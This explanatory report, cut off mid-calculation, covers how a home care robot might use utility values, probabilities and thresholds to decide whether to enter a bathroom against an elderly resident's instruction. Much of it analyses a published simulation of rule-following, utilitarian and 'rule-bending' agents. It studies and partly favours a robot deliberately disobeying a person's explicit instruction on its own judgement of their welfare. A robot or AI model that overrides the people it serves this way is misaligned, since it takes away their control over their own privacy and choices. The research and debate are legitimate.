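# Weighing privacy against safety in a robot's decisions with utility values

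## The choice a robot faces and what a utility model does with it

A care robot helps or watches over someone who is old, ill or disabled, in their own home or in a care home. It sometimes has to choose between the person's privacy and their safety, and its designers must decide in advance how it will choose. One way is to use a utility model, in which the designers give each possible outcome a number for how good or bad it is, and the robot takes the action whose numbers are best.

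Ramanayake and Nallur describe what they call the bathroom dilemma in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*. An elderly person lives alone with a robot that follows them around the house and records their daily activities, so that the recordings will show any cognitive problems. On the way into the bathroom, the resident tells the robot not to follow. Visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, but this time the resident has been inside for more than 15 minutes. The robot can stay outside, go in, or leave to recharge its battery.

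Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) had already asked, in *Pro-Social Rule Breaking as a Benchmark of Ethical Intelligence in Socio-Technical Systems*, after how many minutes the robot should break the resident's privacy rule and check on her. They also suggested varying the resident's condition, which changes the risk of obeying the same instruction at the door. She might have seemed healthy when she went in, or have walked oddly all day; she might be prone to falls, or have Alzheimer's disease.

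### What can go wrong if the robot stays outside

The resident may have fallen. A fall does harm through the injury itself, such as a broken hip or a blow to the head, and through the time the person spends on the floor before anyone comes. By the time the robot has to choose, any injury from the fall has already happened, so the robot can only affect the delay.

Delay is dangerous even when a fall causes no serious injury. *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall*, a review of the research, reports that injury rarely keeps people on the floor. Most have trivial wounds, and their main diagnoses afterwards are dehydration, hypothermia, infections such as pneumonia, and damaged skin. *Comparing the impact of active floor-rise training with video demonstration*, a trial that taught older people to get up from the floor, defines a "long lie" as more than an hour there and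 links it to slower recovery, admission to hospital or residential care, death, and loss of dignity. The link to dignity complicates the picture a little, since people usually cite dignity as a reason for the robot to keep out.

Most waits for help after a fall are shorter than an hour, and *Concept of the term long lie* gives an average of nine to twenty minutes. But longer waits are fairly common among the very old. In *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, Fleming and Brayne (2008) followed 110 people over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year and recorded 265 falls, 82% of them with nobody else present. In 143 falls the person was alone and could not get up. Help came within five minutes in 25 of those falls, but in 40 the person spent an hour or more on the floor. Twenty people had at least one wait of that length. Eight of them had a serious injury from a fall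 during the year, and twelve were admitted to hospital because of one.

Those figures do not show how much harm a quicker rescue would have prevented, because, as Fleming and Brayne point out, an injury can cause a long wait as well as result from one. They also found that many participants had call alarms, but in most of the falls that led to a long wait, the person did not use one. This makes a robot that can raise the alarm unprompted attractive, even if it cannot lift anyone.

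Evidence on deaths supports the same conclusion, with a similar limitation. *The characteristics and risk factors of fatal falls among adults* covers 22,798 deaths from falls among people aged 60 and over in Yunnan, China. The 625 people who were not found promptly survived for less time than those who were. However, because everyone in the sample died, we cannot use it to estimate how many lives earlier discovery would have saved.

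An emergency is still unlikely on any particular visit to the bathroom. Some studies of injuries and hospital admissions support the bathroom's reputation as a dangerous place for old people. But *Characteristics and Risk Factors of Falls Within a Residential Environment* recorded no bathroom falls among the Japanese adults it followed, and it cites another study in which 51 of 1,829 falls happened in bathrooms. Older people tend to underreport falls, so the true share is uncertain.

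### What the resident loses if the robot goes in

"Privacy" covers several things. *A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs for Privacy-Sensitive Robotics* (Rueben, Grimm and colleagues, 2017) divides it into informational, physical, psychological and social privacy, each with further branches, on the grounds that nobody can test a hypothesis about "privacy" as a whole. *A typology of privacy* (Koops and colleagues, 2017) draws on the constitutional law and scholarship of nine jurisdictions to identify eight basic types, with informational privacy overlapping them all. Three kinds of privacy matter most at the bathroom door.

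Bodily privacy is the interest in not being seen undressed, washing or on the toilet. Rueben and colleagues call it modesty, list it under physical privacy, and note that it can lead patients to ask for a doctor of their own sex.

Informational privacy concerns what the robot records, what someone could infer from it, and who gets to see it. In *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) mention hackers, as well as relatives who might use a robot to spy on the person it looks after or film them in a vulnerable state. The recordings in the bathroom case are even more sensitive because they are used to detect cognitive decline. *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of worries about social robots at home, treats control over information about one's own mental states as a separate, psychological kind of privacy.

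Privacy also includes control over who is present. People sometimes want to be alone or to choose their company, and a robot's presence can prevent that even if it doesn't see or record anything.

These losses can occur separately. A neighbour who opens the door sees the resident's body and ends their solitude, but makes no recording. A robot that enters with only its bumper sensor on ends the resident's solitude and nothing more. A robot can also collect information without entering. *Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2018) describes a radio sensor that can detect breathing or a heartbeat through a wall. Anyone who puts a single figure on the loss of privacy therefore has to say which of these losses it includes.

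Entering the bathroom also overrides an instruction, so Ramanayake and Nallur class the case as a conflict between autonomy and well-being. Their other 2022 paper, however, refers to the resident's "privacy preferences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Privacy* distinguishes accounts that define privacy as being inaccessible to others from those that define it as controlling their access. If privacy is control, the two descriptions overlap, because ignoring the instruction is a loss of privacy whatever the robot sees.

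The same article gives an example that also applies to the bathroom. Someone who has fallen into a crevasse is inaccessible to everybody, yet nobody would say that they were enjoying their privacy. A resident lying unconscious on the bathroom floor is in a similar position, because they are inaccessible but have no control over it. Still, the last thing they said about the robot was that it should stay out.

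Eindhoven University of Technology's *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home* describes both reactions. One side of the debate holds that being filmed naked in the bath is better than lying there unconscious and unnoticed. Lambèr Royakkers, the philosopher of technology who comments on the debate, asks who would really want a camera following them while they bathe, and says a balance is needed. A utility model calculates that balance by assigning numerical values to privacy and safety.

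### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number that says how good an outcome is for the purpose of a decision. The robot outside the door does not know which outcome it will get, because it does not know whether the resident is in trouble. So it compares expected utilities. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

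EU(option) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome if the robot takes that option, u₁ is the utility of that outcome, and so on for the other outcomes.

Take two options and two possible states of the resident. The utilities below are invented, and chosen to keep the sums easy.

| | Resident is fine | Resident has collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stays outside | 0 | −100 |
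| Robot goes in | −8 | −28 |

If the resident is fine and the robot leaves them alone, no utility is lost. If the robot walks in on them, the loss is 8. This is the privacy cost, the utility lost because someone is seen, heard or recorded, or has things inferred about them, against their wishes. If the resident has collapsed and nobody finds them for a long time, the loss is 100. If the robot finds them now, the loss is 20 for the collapse plus the same 8 for the intrusion.

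Suppose the probability of a collapse is 5%. Then:

- Staying outside: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−100) = −5
- Going in: 0.95 × (−8) + 0.05 × (−28) = −7.6 − 1.4 = −9

Staying outside has the higher expected utility, so the robot waits. Now let the probability rise to 20%, perhaps because more time has passed:

- Staying outside: 0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × (−100) = −20
- Going in: 0.80 × (−8) + 0.20 × (−28) = −6.4 − 5.6 = −12

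This time the robot goes in because the probability has changed. The values assigned to the resident's privacy and safety are the same as before.

A robot with more options needs more rows in the table. Ramanayake and Nallur consider a robot that can call a care worker. The resident might mind a familiar carer more or less than a machine with a camera. Unnecessary calls also take the carer away from someone elsewhere who may need help, so a table with that row has to include the possible harm to that person.

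### Why only differences count, and why adding needs a common unit

The size of a utility means nothing by itself. Adding 1,000 to all four entries in the table gives, at a 5% risk, a score of 995 for staying outside and 991 for going in. The gap is still 4, so the robot still waits. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes the gap but not the ranking. We therefore learn very little from a designer's report that a robot "gives privacy a value of 8" unless we know the other values on the scale. The useful fact in this example is that an intrusion lowers utility by a tenth of the amount that finding a collapsed resident early raises it (8 against 80).

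For the same reason, harm that the robot cannot affect drops out of the decision. Suppose the fall broke the resident's hip, and the designer subtracts another 50 for the fracture from both entries in the right-hand column. At a 5% risk, staying outside now scores −7.5 and going in scores −11.5, so the gap is still 4. However serious the fracture is, the robot cannot undo it by opening the door, and safety affects the comparison only through what finding the resident earlier would change.

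Adding privacy and safety together also requires a common unit. Suppose a designer measures intrusion with a questionnaire, on which being walked in on scores 4 out of 7, and measures danger as the resident's expected extra time on the floor, which is 30 minutes if the robot stays out. If the robot compares the raw numbers, it goes in, because 30 is greater than 4. If the designer records the same half hour as 0.5 hours, the robot stays out, even though nothing about the resident has changed.

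The designer still needs an exchange rate, meaning the number of minutes on the floor that are as bad as one point of intrusion. With that rate, the model can add the two quantities. Switching from minutes to hours doesn't affect the comparison, because the rate is converted too. Some philosophers doubt that a sound rate exists for values this different, but any model that adds them uses one, even if its designer never wrote it down.

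### The parts of a model

Any utility model for the bathroom case needs four parts, and each can be wrong while the other three are right.

1. An estimate of danger. This covers how probable it is that something has happened, given the time elapsed and what the robot knows of the resident's health and history, and how much worse things get if nobody comes.
2. A privacy cost for each option. It depends on which kinds of privacy the designer counts, and on the robot's equipment.
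3. Weights. A weight is the factor by which the model multiplies one value's score before adding the scores, and it does the work of the exchange rate. One resident may dread being seen far more than another does, and the weights are where that difference can enter.
4. A combining rule. The simplest is the weighted sum, which adds each option's weighted scores and picks the highest total; Ramanayake and Nallur give one of the robots in their simulation of the case a rule of this type. Other rules refuse to trade freely. A designer could forbid entry outright below some level of danger and compare utilities only above it.

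Designers like numbers because other people can inspect them, test them on cases before a robot enters anyone's home, and change one without rebuilding the rest. Ramanayake and Nallur argue that a robot's makers should be explicit about how it resolves conflicts between values, so that its behaviour surprises nobody and a care home can check it against its own principles. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), a proposal for a care-home robot that may refuse harmful requests, goes further, claiming that no service robot can be truly ethical unless it explicitly deliberates over the implications of its actions, though it need not do so with numbers.

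Critics worry that expressing a guess as a number makes it look like a measurement. Some object to trading privacy against safety at all. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy, and these critics doubt that privacy is much of a right if it gives way whenever a calculation goes against it. Others think "privacy" is a label for several goods with little in common, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Raymond Geuss. If they are right, there may be no single thing for a privacy score to measure.

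## A complete model worked through: the bathroom simulation

Ramanayake and Nallur presented their bathroom case at the International Conference on Social Robotics in 2023. It is a computer simulation that compares three ways for a robot to decide, and it has all four parts of a utility model. They published their formulas, so anyone can recalculate most of the robot's choices by hand. They wrote the formulas for the simulator and warn that a real robot would need more accurate ones, so a care home cannot use the results to decide how long its robot should wait. The results do show how the parts of a model work together and how much a single number can change what the robot does.

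Some of the scores below are not in the published results. They were calculated for this report from the printed formulas, and Ramanayake and Nallur are not responsible for them.

### The simulated home

The home is a grid of 13 by 13 squares, and time passes in steps of 30 seconds. The resident walks along a preset path into the bathroom and, in most runs, back to the kitchen. The robot can see up to three squares away, but not through walls. Its battery holds 100 units, loses 0.2 per step and gains 3 per step on the charger.

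The resident can tell the robot to move away, stay out of a named room, or keep following. The robot accepts instructions only from someone it can see, so a resident behind the bathroom wall cannot call it in or tell it that all is well. The robot also cannot knock or ask a question, so it has to decide whether to wait, enter or recharge based on the time elapsed, its battery level and the resident's records.

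Two pieces of software control the robot. A base program proposes actions. Its first priority is to recharge the robot when the battery falls below 5%, and its second is to follow the resident, or go to where the robot last saw them if they are out of sight. An ethical governor, which checks or ranks proposed actions before the robot carries them out, then recommends one or more of them. If it recommends several, the base program chooses among them using its priorities, so the robot enters the bathroom when going in and staying out are tied.

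### How the governor scores each action

At every step the governor scores each action on autonomy, wellbeing and availability. Autonomy has four possible scores:

- 1 if the robot obeys an instruction
- 0 if the resident has given no instruction
- −0.7 if the robot disobeys an instruction
- −1 if the robot physically restrains the resident

Privacy has no score of its own. Ramanayake and Nallur count the resident's request under autonomy, so going into the bathroom against that request carries the same penalty as ignoring any other instruction, whether the robot records the resident undressed or keeps its camera off. If the resident says nothing at the door, going in carries no penalty, and following the resident in has the higher total score once the resident has been out of sight for a single step.

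Wellbeing is 0.7 if the robot heads for the place where it last saw the resident, which in this case means going in. For every other action it depends on T, the number of steps since the robot lost sight of them:

W = 2 / (1 + e^x) − 1

x = h × (1 − t) × (T − (T̄ + σ)) / 2

t = 1 / (1 + e^(p − 2))

The average bathroom visit, T̄, lasts 20 steps, with a standard deviation, σ, of 10 steps. The resident's health, h, is rated from 0 to 1, and p is the number of past emergencies. In the normal case, where h is 1 and p is 0, the score starts at 0.71 when the robot loses sight of the resident, reaches 0 after 15 minutes and drops to −0.71 after half an hour. It then approaches −1 without reaching it.

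Availability measures whether the robot has enough charge to do its job. With b as the battery level, it is

y = 1.25 − 28.125 / (b + 12.5)

This gives a y of 1 for a full battery, 0 at 10% charge and −1 for an empty one. When y falls below 0.4, at about 21% charge, going to the charger gets a bonus equal to the absolute value of y. The bonus raises a negative score to zero and doubles a positive one.

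### Three ways of choosing

The rule-following agent represents deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules and duties, and it has three rules. If a resident tells it to stay out of a room, it may not enter until the same resident tells it to continue following. It must move away when told to. It may not go to the charger while its battery is above 25%. Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately left gaps, such as the lack of a time limit on the room rule, because nobody can write rules for every situation in a real home.

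The utilitarian agent ignores the rules and adds up the scores:

Total = (autonomy + wellbeing + A × e^(−A)) / 3

Here A is the availability score. Autonomy and wellbeing have equal weight, while the exponential makes a low battery affect the total much more than a high one. A full battery adds 0.37 to the sum inside the brackets and an empty one subtracts 2.72. To reduce noise, the governor then sets any total above 0.5 to 1 and any total below 0 to 0.

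The third agent bends rules. Ramanayake and Nallur take the idea of pro-social rule bending from a 2006 article by E. W. Morrison in the *Journal of Management*, and define it as breaking a rule intentionally to improve the welfare of one or more of the people affected. Their agent follows the same three rules by default but can overrule them, in four stages:

1. The governor notes which rules an action would break and calculates its scores on the three values.
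2. It looks for similar situations in a knowledge base of past cases. Each case records what the robot perceived, the scores, the action, an expert's opinion on whether the action was acceptable, and the intention behind it.
3. The three most similar cases vote, and closer matches count for more. An experienced elder-care practitioner checked the knowledge base.
4. The governor compares the action's scores with thresholds that depend on the robot's "character", a set of numbers from 1 to 10 for how much it should care about each value. In the simulation these are 9 for wellbeing, 3 for autonomy and 3 for availability.

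The agent strongly favours breaking a rule only if both the expert opinion and the robot's character support it. The numbers 9 and 3 set thresholds and do not multiply anything, so they are not strictly weights. Nallur's slides about the project, *A Virtuous Care-Robot*, describe how the thresholds work in a related robot that reminds people to take their medicine. The higher the number for a value, the lower the score an action needs on that value before the governor will bend a rule.

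### What the three agents did

Ramanayake and Nallur ran each agent through five cases. In every case the resident tells the robot not to follow.

| Case | Rule-follower | Utilitarian | Rule-bender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ten-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| 2. Resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| 3. Twenty-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
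| 4. Ten-minute visit, battery at 8% | Charges at step 26 | Charges at step 1, returns to where it last saw the resident at 9, charges at 36, returns at 44 | Charges at step 26, returns at 47 |
| 5. Ten-minute visit, three past emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

The step count begins at the start of the run, when the resident is still on the way to the bathroom. We can tell because in case 3 the visit lasts 40 steps and the rule-bender still disturbs the resident at step 43.

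In Case 2, the emergency, the rule-follower waits outside indefinitely. The utilitarian goes in after 2 hours and 15 minutes, well beyond the hour that defines a long lie, and the rule-bender goes in after 21 and a half minutes. Ramanayake and Nallur conclude that the rule-follower and the utilitarian might both be too late to get help, and that the rule-bender's timing suits the situation better.

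In Case 3, the same timing leads the rule-bender to break the instruction for nothing, because the resident is fine and only taking longer than usual. Ramanayake and Nallur accept that the other two agents did better here, and blame the robot's limited view. That limitation is hard to escape, because at step 43 the robot has exactly the same information whether the resident has collapsed or is having a long bath. If it goes in at that step to help in the first situation, it must also go in during the second. Whether step 43 is a good choice therefore depends on how often each situation happens, which can't be determined from five hand-picked cases.

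In case 4 the utilitarian leaves for the charger straight away. With the battery at 8%, availability contributes 0 to the sum for charging and −0.14 for any other action, and at step 1 the options barely differ otherwise. The rule-bender stays near the resident until step 26, although its knowledge base suggested charging from step 13. Ramanayake and Nallur take this as evidence that the agent does not overdo its rule bending. However, it is unclear why the agent leaves at step 26. At the stated rate of use, the battery would fall below 5% at around step 16, and recharging would then become the base program's top priority.

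### Why the utilitarian waits more than two hours

The utilitarian's delay in case 2 does much of the work in the comparison, so it is worth finding out where it comes from. Staying out and going in have the same availability score, which leaves autonomy and wellbeing:

- Staying out: 1 + W
- Going in: −0.7 + 0.7 = 0

Obeying the resident scores 1.7 more than disobeying them (1 against −0.7), and going in can raise the wellbeing score by at most 1.7 (from a floor of −1 to 0.7). Waiting therefore never scores lower than going in, even if the resident has been in the bathroom for a week. Because W never quite falls to −1, staying out always scores slightly more than 0, and with exact arithmetic the robot would never go in.

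As W approaches −1, however, the two totals become so close that rounding could make the governor treat them as equal. It would then recommend both actions, and the base program, which favors following the resident, would take the robot inside.

The published timings fit this explanation. If the robot loses sight of the resident about 15 steps into the run, and the governor treats two totals as equal once they differ by less than about a millionth, the formulas produce a tie at about step 271 in case 2 and step 82 in case 5, as in the table. Fitting two numbers with two assumptions proves little by itself. But the 15-step assumption also implies that the rule-bender went in after the resident had been out of sight for 28 steps in case 2. That is close to the time Ramanayake and Nallur report, which is around the average visit length plus one standard deviation, or 30 steps.

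If this is right, the robot goes in at step 271 because a difference has become too small to register. Nothing changes in the bathroom at that point, and the timing would not reflect any judgement about how long is too long.

### The mismatch in case 5

The same timings reveal a problem with case 5. The table has the resident spending 20 steps in the bathroom. If they went in at around step 15, they would have left by about step 35, but the utilitarian goes in to check on them at step 82. The numbers conflict even without the 15-step estimate. To still be inside at step 82, the resident must have gone in at step 62 or later, but the rule-bender finds them there at step 23.

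The same row appears in the preprint and in Ramanayake and Nallur's own copy of the conference chapter. The most likely explanation is that the resident never came out in this run, as in case 2, and that the table repeats the ten minutes from case 1 by mistake. Alternatively, the robot may have failed to notice the resident leave. Ramanayake and Nallur complain that the utilitarian's wait was still far too long compared with the average visit, which suggests they thought the resident was still inside.

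The difference affects how we should judge the rule-bender, which they praise for recognising the resident's history and acting on it. The robot entered the bathroom at step 23, when the resident had been out of sight for perhaps eight steps, or four minutes. That was a quick rescue if the resident had collapsed. But if the visit lasted ten minutes, as the table lists, the robot ignored an instruction not to enter and walked in on someone less than halfway through an ordinary trip to the bathroom.

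Both versions contain two smaller errors, neither of which changes the results above. On the way out, the resident repeats the instruction not to follow, but this must be a mistake for the instruction to carry on following. One inequality sign in the utilitarian's cut-off rule is reversed, although the meaning is clear from the accompanying text.

### How much depends on the weights

The utilitarian's scores for going in and staying out are so close that small changes have large effects. The table below shows how long a resident in the normal case must be out of sight before going in scores higher than staying out. Where a weight changes, the sum is divided by the new total weight so that the cut-offs still apply to the same scale.

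| Change to the utilitarian agent | Steps out of sight | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never (a tie at about 256) | Never (about 128) |
| Wellbeing weighs 1% more than autonomy | 110 | 55 |
| Disobeying scores −0.6 instead of −0.7 | 79 | 40 |
| Disobeying scores −0.5 | 67 | 33 |
| Wellbeing weighs twice as much as autonomy | 35 | 18 |
| Wellbeing weighs three times as much | 25 | 13 |

If −0.7 is changed to −0.5, going in now scores 0.2, so it becomes the better option once W falls below −0.8, which happens after 67 steps. If it is changed to −0.8, waiting scores higher by a clear margin however long the resident is gone, with no tie that could lead to a rescue. Ramanayake and Nallur give no reason for choosing −0.7 over nearby values, beyond ranking disobedience as less serious than physical restraint.

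The last row matters most for the comparison between the agents. The rule-bender has a preference of 9 for wellbeing and 3 for autonomy, while the utilitarian weighs them equally. If we give the utilitarian the same 9 to 3 preference as weights, going in scores higher when

(3 × −0.7) + (9 × 0.7) > (3 × 1) + (9 × W)

The left side is 4.2, so the robot goes in once W falls below 0.13, which happens after the person has been out of sight for about 25 steps. In case 2, it would go in at around step 41 of the run, just before the rule-bender does.

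This reweighted utilitarian would also match the rule-bender in the other two cases without complications. It would stay out during the ten-minute visit in case 1 and intrude needlessly in case 3. So most of the gap between 271 and 43 comes from giving one agent a strong preference for wellbeing and the other none, and we can learn little from it about utilitarian ethics. Similarly, giving the rule-follower one extra rule, allowing entry after 30 steps out of sight, would make it match the rule-bender in the first three cases.

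Thresholds and weights work differently, so there is no single correct way to give both agents the same preference, but equal weights are a particularly poor match for 9 and 3. Nallur's slides also describe the utilitarian as having a higher preference for wellbeing, similar to the rule-bender's, and call its behaviour unpredictable despite this. That description fits neither the published formula, which has equal weights, nor the published result, since even a 1% preference for wellbeing would bring the robot in at around step 125. The slides may describe another version of the agent.

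The rule-bender may still have advantages that these cases do not test. It can explain a decision by citing the rule, the expert opinion and the similar cases behind it, and a care home can correct it by changing those cases. Nallur reports a study in which care workers and older adults gained significantly more trust, on average, in rule-bending robots than in the comparison robots. It was a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a person secretly controls the robot, so it measured how people react to rule bending, not whether the software bends rules at the right time. Nallur also reports that the agent coped better with unfamiliar situations as its knowledge base grew, but had limited success in applying cases from one kind of dilemma to another.

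We cannot work out the rule-bender's timing (steps 43 and 23) from the paper, because it includes neither the stored cases nor the formula that turns 9 and 3 into thresholds. But Ramanayake and Nallur released their code. The utilitarian's whole method fits on one line, which made it possible to check its timing and find its flaw.

### Two faults in the wellbeing formula

Better weights would not fix everything, because the wellbeing formula itself behaves strangely for the residents who most need checking on.

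In the formula, past emergencies make the curve steeper but don't change where it crosses zero, which is always 15 minutes after the robot loses sight of the resident. After that point, the score falls faster for someone with a history of emergencies. At 20 minutes, it is −0.95 with three past emergencies and −0.29 with none. Before that point, however, a steeper curve means a higher score. Five minutes into the visit, the score is almost 1 with three past emergencies and 0.53 with none, which implies that the robot is more confident about the resident who has had more emergencies. A history of emergencies should instead lower the robot's confidence sooner.

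The original utilitarian waits so long that this fault doesn't show, but it would with the 9 to 3 weights. The robot would check on a resident with no history of emergencies after about 25 steps and on a resident with three past emergencies after about 29, so the history would delay help by two minutes. This is also the one place where the reweighted utilitarian clearly does worse than the rule-bender, which went in much earlier in case 5 than in case 2. The fault is in the danger estimate, though, so any rule that relied on the same score would have it too.

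The health score, h, causes a similar problem. Ramanayake and Nallur do not say which end of the scale is good, but they use 1 for the normal case, so a lower score presumably means worse health. Lowering h flattens the curve, so the robot waits longer before going in. If disobeying scores −0.5, it goes in after 67 steps when h is 1, but after 104 when h is 0.5. At h = 0 the exponent is always zero, which makes W zero too, so time out of sight has no effect. The utilitarian robot with equal weights would then score staying out at 1 and going in at 0, and would leave a resident with the lowest health score alone until its battery ran out.

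Both faults arise because history and health change only the steepness of the curve. A designer could fix them by making the zero point come earlier for residents with past emergencies or poor health, so that the robot's concern starts to outweigh its confidence after, say, 8 minutes for a frail resident and 15 for a healthy one.

Even then, the model would contain no probabilities. The wellbeing score decreases the longer the robot goes without seeing the resident, and Ramanayake and Nallur chose the rate of decrease without using data on accidents. A score of −0.3 after 20 minutes could correspond to a 1% or a 30% chance of a collapse, and the robot needs that probability to compare expected utilities.

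## Estimating the danger and deciding when to check

The robot outside the bathroom has only indirect evidence of what is happening inside. The evidence might be that the resident went in 20 minutes ago, that something hit the floor, or that the resident had a stroke last year. The robot has to estimate the probability of an emergency from this evidence, and it needs a threshold above which checking is worth the intrusion.

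### From evidence to a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if collapsed) / P(evidence if well)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It is large when the evidence is common in emergencies and rare otherwise, and close to 1 when the evidence is about equally common in both cases.

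The calculation starts with a prior, the probability of an emergency before the robot has noticed anything unusual. In a year, Fleming and Brayne's participants, all over 90, averaged 1.3 falls that left them alone and unable to get up. If one in ten of those falls happens in the bathroom and a resident goes there six times a day, the prior is about 1 in 17,000 per visit. It would be lower for younger residents, since only one in four Americans aged 65 and over reports any fall in a year, according to the CDC's *Older Adult Falls Data*. Strokes and other emergencies would raise it.

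The longer a resident stays inside, the more likely it is that they have collapsed, because a well resident would usually have come out. In the simulation, visits average 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 5. These figures alone don't determine how often a well resident stays for half an hour, so the table gives results for two distributions with that mean and standard deviation. They are the normal distribution (the bell curve) and the lognormal, which has a longer tail that allows for the occasional long bath.

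| Minutes inside | Well residents still inside (bell curve) | Probability of emergency | Well residents still inside (long tail) | Probability of emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16% | 0.04% | 14% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 0.26% | 4.4% | 0.13% |
| 25 | 0.13% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 0.003% | 65% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

After half an hour, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 60. A robot that has observed a few dozen visits will have seen almost none that long, so it cannot tell from experience which estimate is right.

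The robot can include other evidence in the same way. Suppose it hears a thud in half of all collapses and in one ordinary visit in a hundred, for example when somebody drops a shampoo bottle. The likelihood ratio is then 50, so a thud raises the probability at 15 minutes from 0.04% to about 2%. Silence is much weaker evidence, because people who are well are often quiet in the bathroom too. Medical history changes the prior, so a resident who is ten times as likely to fall starts with a probability of 1 in 1,700.

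Multiplying likelihood ratios like this is only correct if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the resident is well, and often they aren't. For example, someone who knocks over a shelf will make a noise and then spend ten minutes tidying up. A robot that treats the noise and the delay as separate warnings will overestimate the danger.

### The break-even probability

Let c be the privacy cost of going in and H the harm that going in averts if there is an emergency. With p as the probability of an emergency, the expected costs are:

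- Staying out: p × H
- Going in: c

Going in costs less when p × H is greater than c, which means when

p > c / H

This is the break-even probability. If c is 1 and H is 200, it is 1/200, or 0.5%. In the first worked example, c was 8 and H was 80, so the break-even probability was 10%. That is why the robot stayed out at 5% and went in at 20%.

The formula counts the loss of privacy even when the resident has collapsed. Some people would say that a person on the floor loses nothing by being found. If so, the break-even probability becomes c / (c + H), which is 1/201 here, almost the same as before.

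With a threshold of 0.5%, the robot goes in after about 21 minutes using the bell curve and about 26 using the long-tailed curve. The two curves give very different estimates of the danger at half an hour, but the times for checking differ by only five minutes. For the resident with a history of falls, who is ten times as likely to fall, the robot now checks earlier, as it should, after about 16 minutes with either curve.

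Like c, H is hard to estimate, and nobody has measured it directly. *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall* reports that one in eight older people who fall spend more than an hour on the floor. *Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory* (2026), the protocol for an English study of long lies, puts the figure at about one in five. It also calls the evidence on the resulting harm weak, and the link with deaths inconclusive, because past studies were small and defined a long lie differently. The study set out to examine about 115,000 ambulance calls, an estimated 16,000 of them involving a long lie, and to look for the point at which time on the floor becomes harmful. A designer could use such a result to work out how quickly H shrinks as the robot waits.

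The evidence is clearer that the worst outcomes are very bad. Morin, Somme and Corvol (2024), in *Rhabdomyolysis in older adults*, studied 343 patients at a French hospital with signs of severe muscle breakdown, which can damage the kidneys. Among those aged 70 and over, the main cause was lying immobile for a long time after a fall. Of all the patients, 58% had acute kidney failure and 10.5% died in hospital within 30 days. All were ill enough to be admitted, so the figures do not apply to everyone who spends an hour on the floor.

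Getting someone up can also take time after they are found. In ten of the falls that Fleming and Brayne recorded, somebody was already there but took between five minutes and an hour to get the person off the floor. According to the English protocol, ambulance services may give such calls low priority, and waits for low-priority calls have grown. If help takes two hours to arrive whatever the robot does, opening the door 20 minutes earlier averts less harm than a designer might assume. At an H of 50, the break-even probability rises to 2%, and at 1,000 it falls to 0.1%.

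### Knocking first

As a third option, the robot can knock and call out before opening the bathroom door, as most people would. Suppose the probability of an emergency is 1%, c is 1 and H is 200. Knocking lowers utility by 0.1 because it disturbs the resident slightly, and a resident who is well answers 90% of the time. The robot goes in only if it gets no reassuring answer.

- Staying out: 0.01 × 200 = 2
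- Going in: 1
- Knocking first: 0.1 + (0.99 × 0.1 × 1) + (0.01 × 1) = 0.209

In the last line, 0.1 is the utility lost by the knock itself, 0.099 is the expected loss from walking in on a well resident who didn't answer, and 0.01 is the loss from entering when there is an emergency. Knocking loses about a fifth as much utility as going straight in, and about a tenth as much as staying out.

Knocking helps because the robot learns from whether anyone answers. Silence raises the probability of an emergency from 1% to about 9%, while an answer removes the reason for going in. Knocking is also worthwhile at a much lower probability of an emergency than entering is. With these numbers, it is better than staying out when that probability is above 0.1%, and better than going straight in when it is below 89%.

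This example assumes that the robot can hear and understand the reply, and that a resident in trouble never claims to be fine. It also assumes that the robot goes in promptly if there is no reply, so knocking does not delay a rescue by enough to matter.

If the resident is hard of hearing and answers only half the time, the expected loss from knocking rises to 0.605, because the robot walks in on a well person far more often. If the resident answers only 10% of the time, the expected loss is 1.001, and the robot might as well go straight in. A designer could restore much of the benefit of knocking by having the robot flash the bathroom light, provided the resident can see it and has some way to reply.

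A more worrying failure is a person in trouble telling the robot that they are fine. Fleming and Brayne asked people why they had not used their call alarms. One wanted to get up unaided and was annoyed at needing help. Another was wearing her alarm when she fell in the bathroom, but feared that using it would get her taken to hospital. People like this might well give a robot false reassurance. If a fifth of those in trouble did so, the expected loss from knocking would be 0.607, which is still less than from going in. If about 40% did, knocking would no longer be better.

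Not everyone would count all of those cases as failures, because a resident who understands the risk and prefers to struggle up alone has made a choice about their own body. Overriding that choice is different from rescuing a person who cannot speak. But in Fleming and Brayne's study, severe cognitive impairment was the only characteristic that predicted long waits on the floor, with about eight times the odds after adjustment. A carer found one participant confused on the floor, believing she had set off her alarm when she had not. Residents with severe cognitive impairment therefore most need checking on, and their own word is the least reliable.

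Monitoring systems already use versions of this idea. *PATROL*, a paper on monitoring elderly people anonymously, describes a smartphone app that sends an alert when a routine activity is overdue. The app waits 5 minutes past the usual time for critical activities such as taking medication, and 30 minutes for others. It alerts the older person first, and a carer only if the person doesn't respond.

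### Deciding more than once

The break-even formula treats staying out as final, but a real robot can wait a few minutes and then decide again. Waiting has a benefit because the resident may walk out.

Take the same 1% probability and leave knocking aside for a moment. Suppose a well resident has a 50% chance of coming out in the next five minutes, and that a delay of five minutes costs a collapsed resident 10. Waiting and then going in if nobody has emerged costs

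(0.99 × 0.5 × 1) + (0.01 × 11) = 0.605

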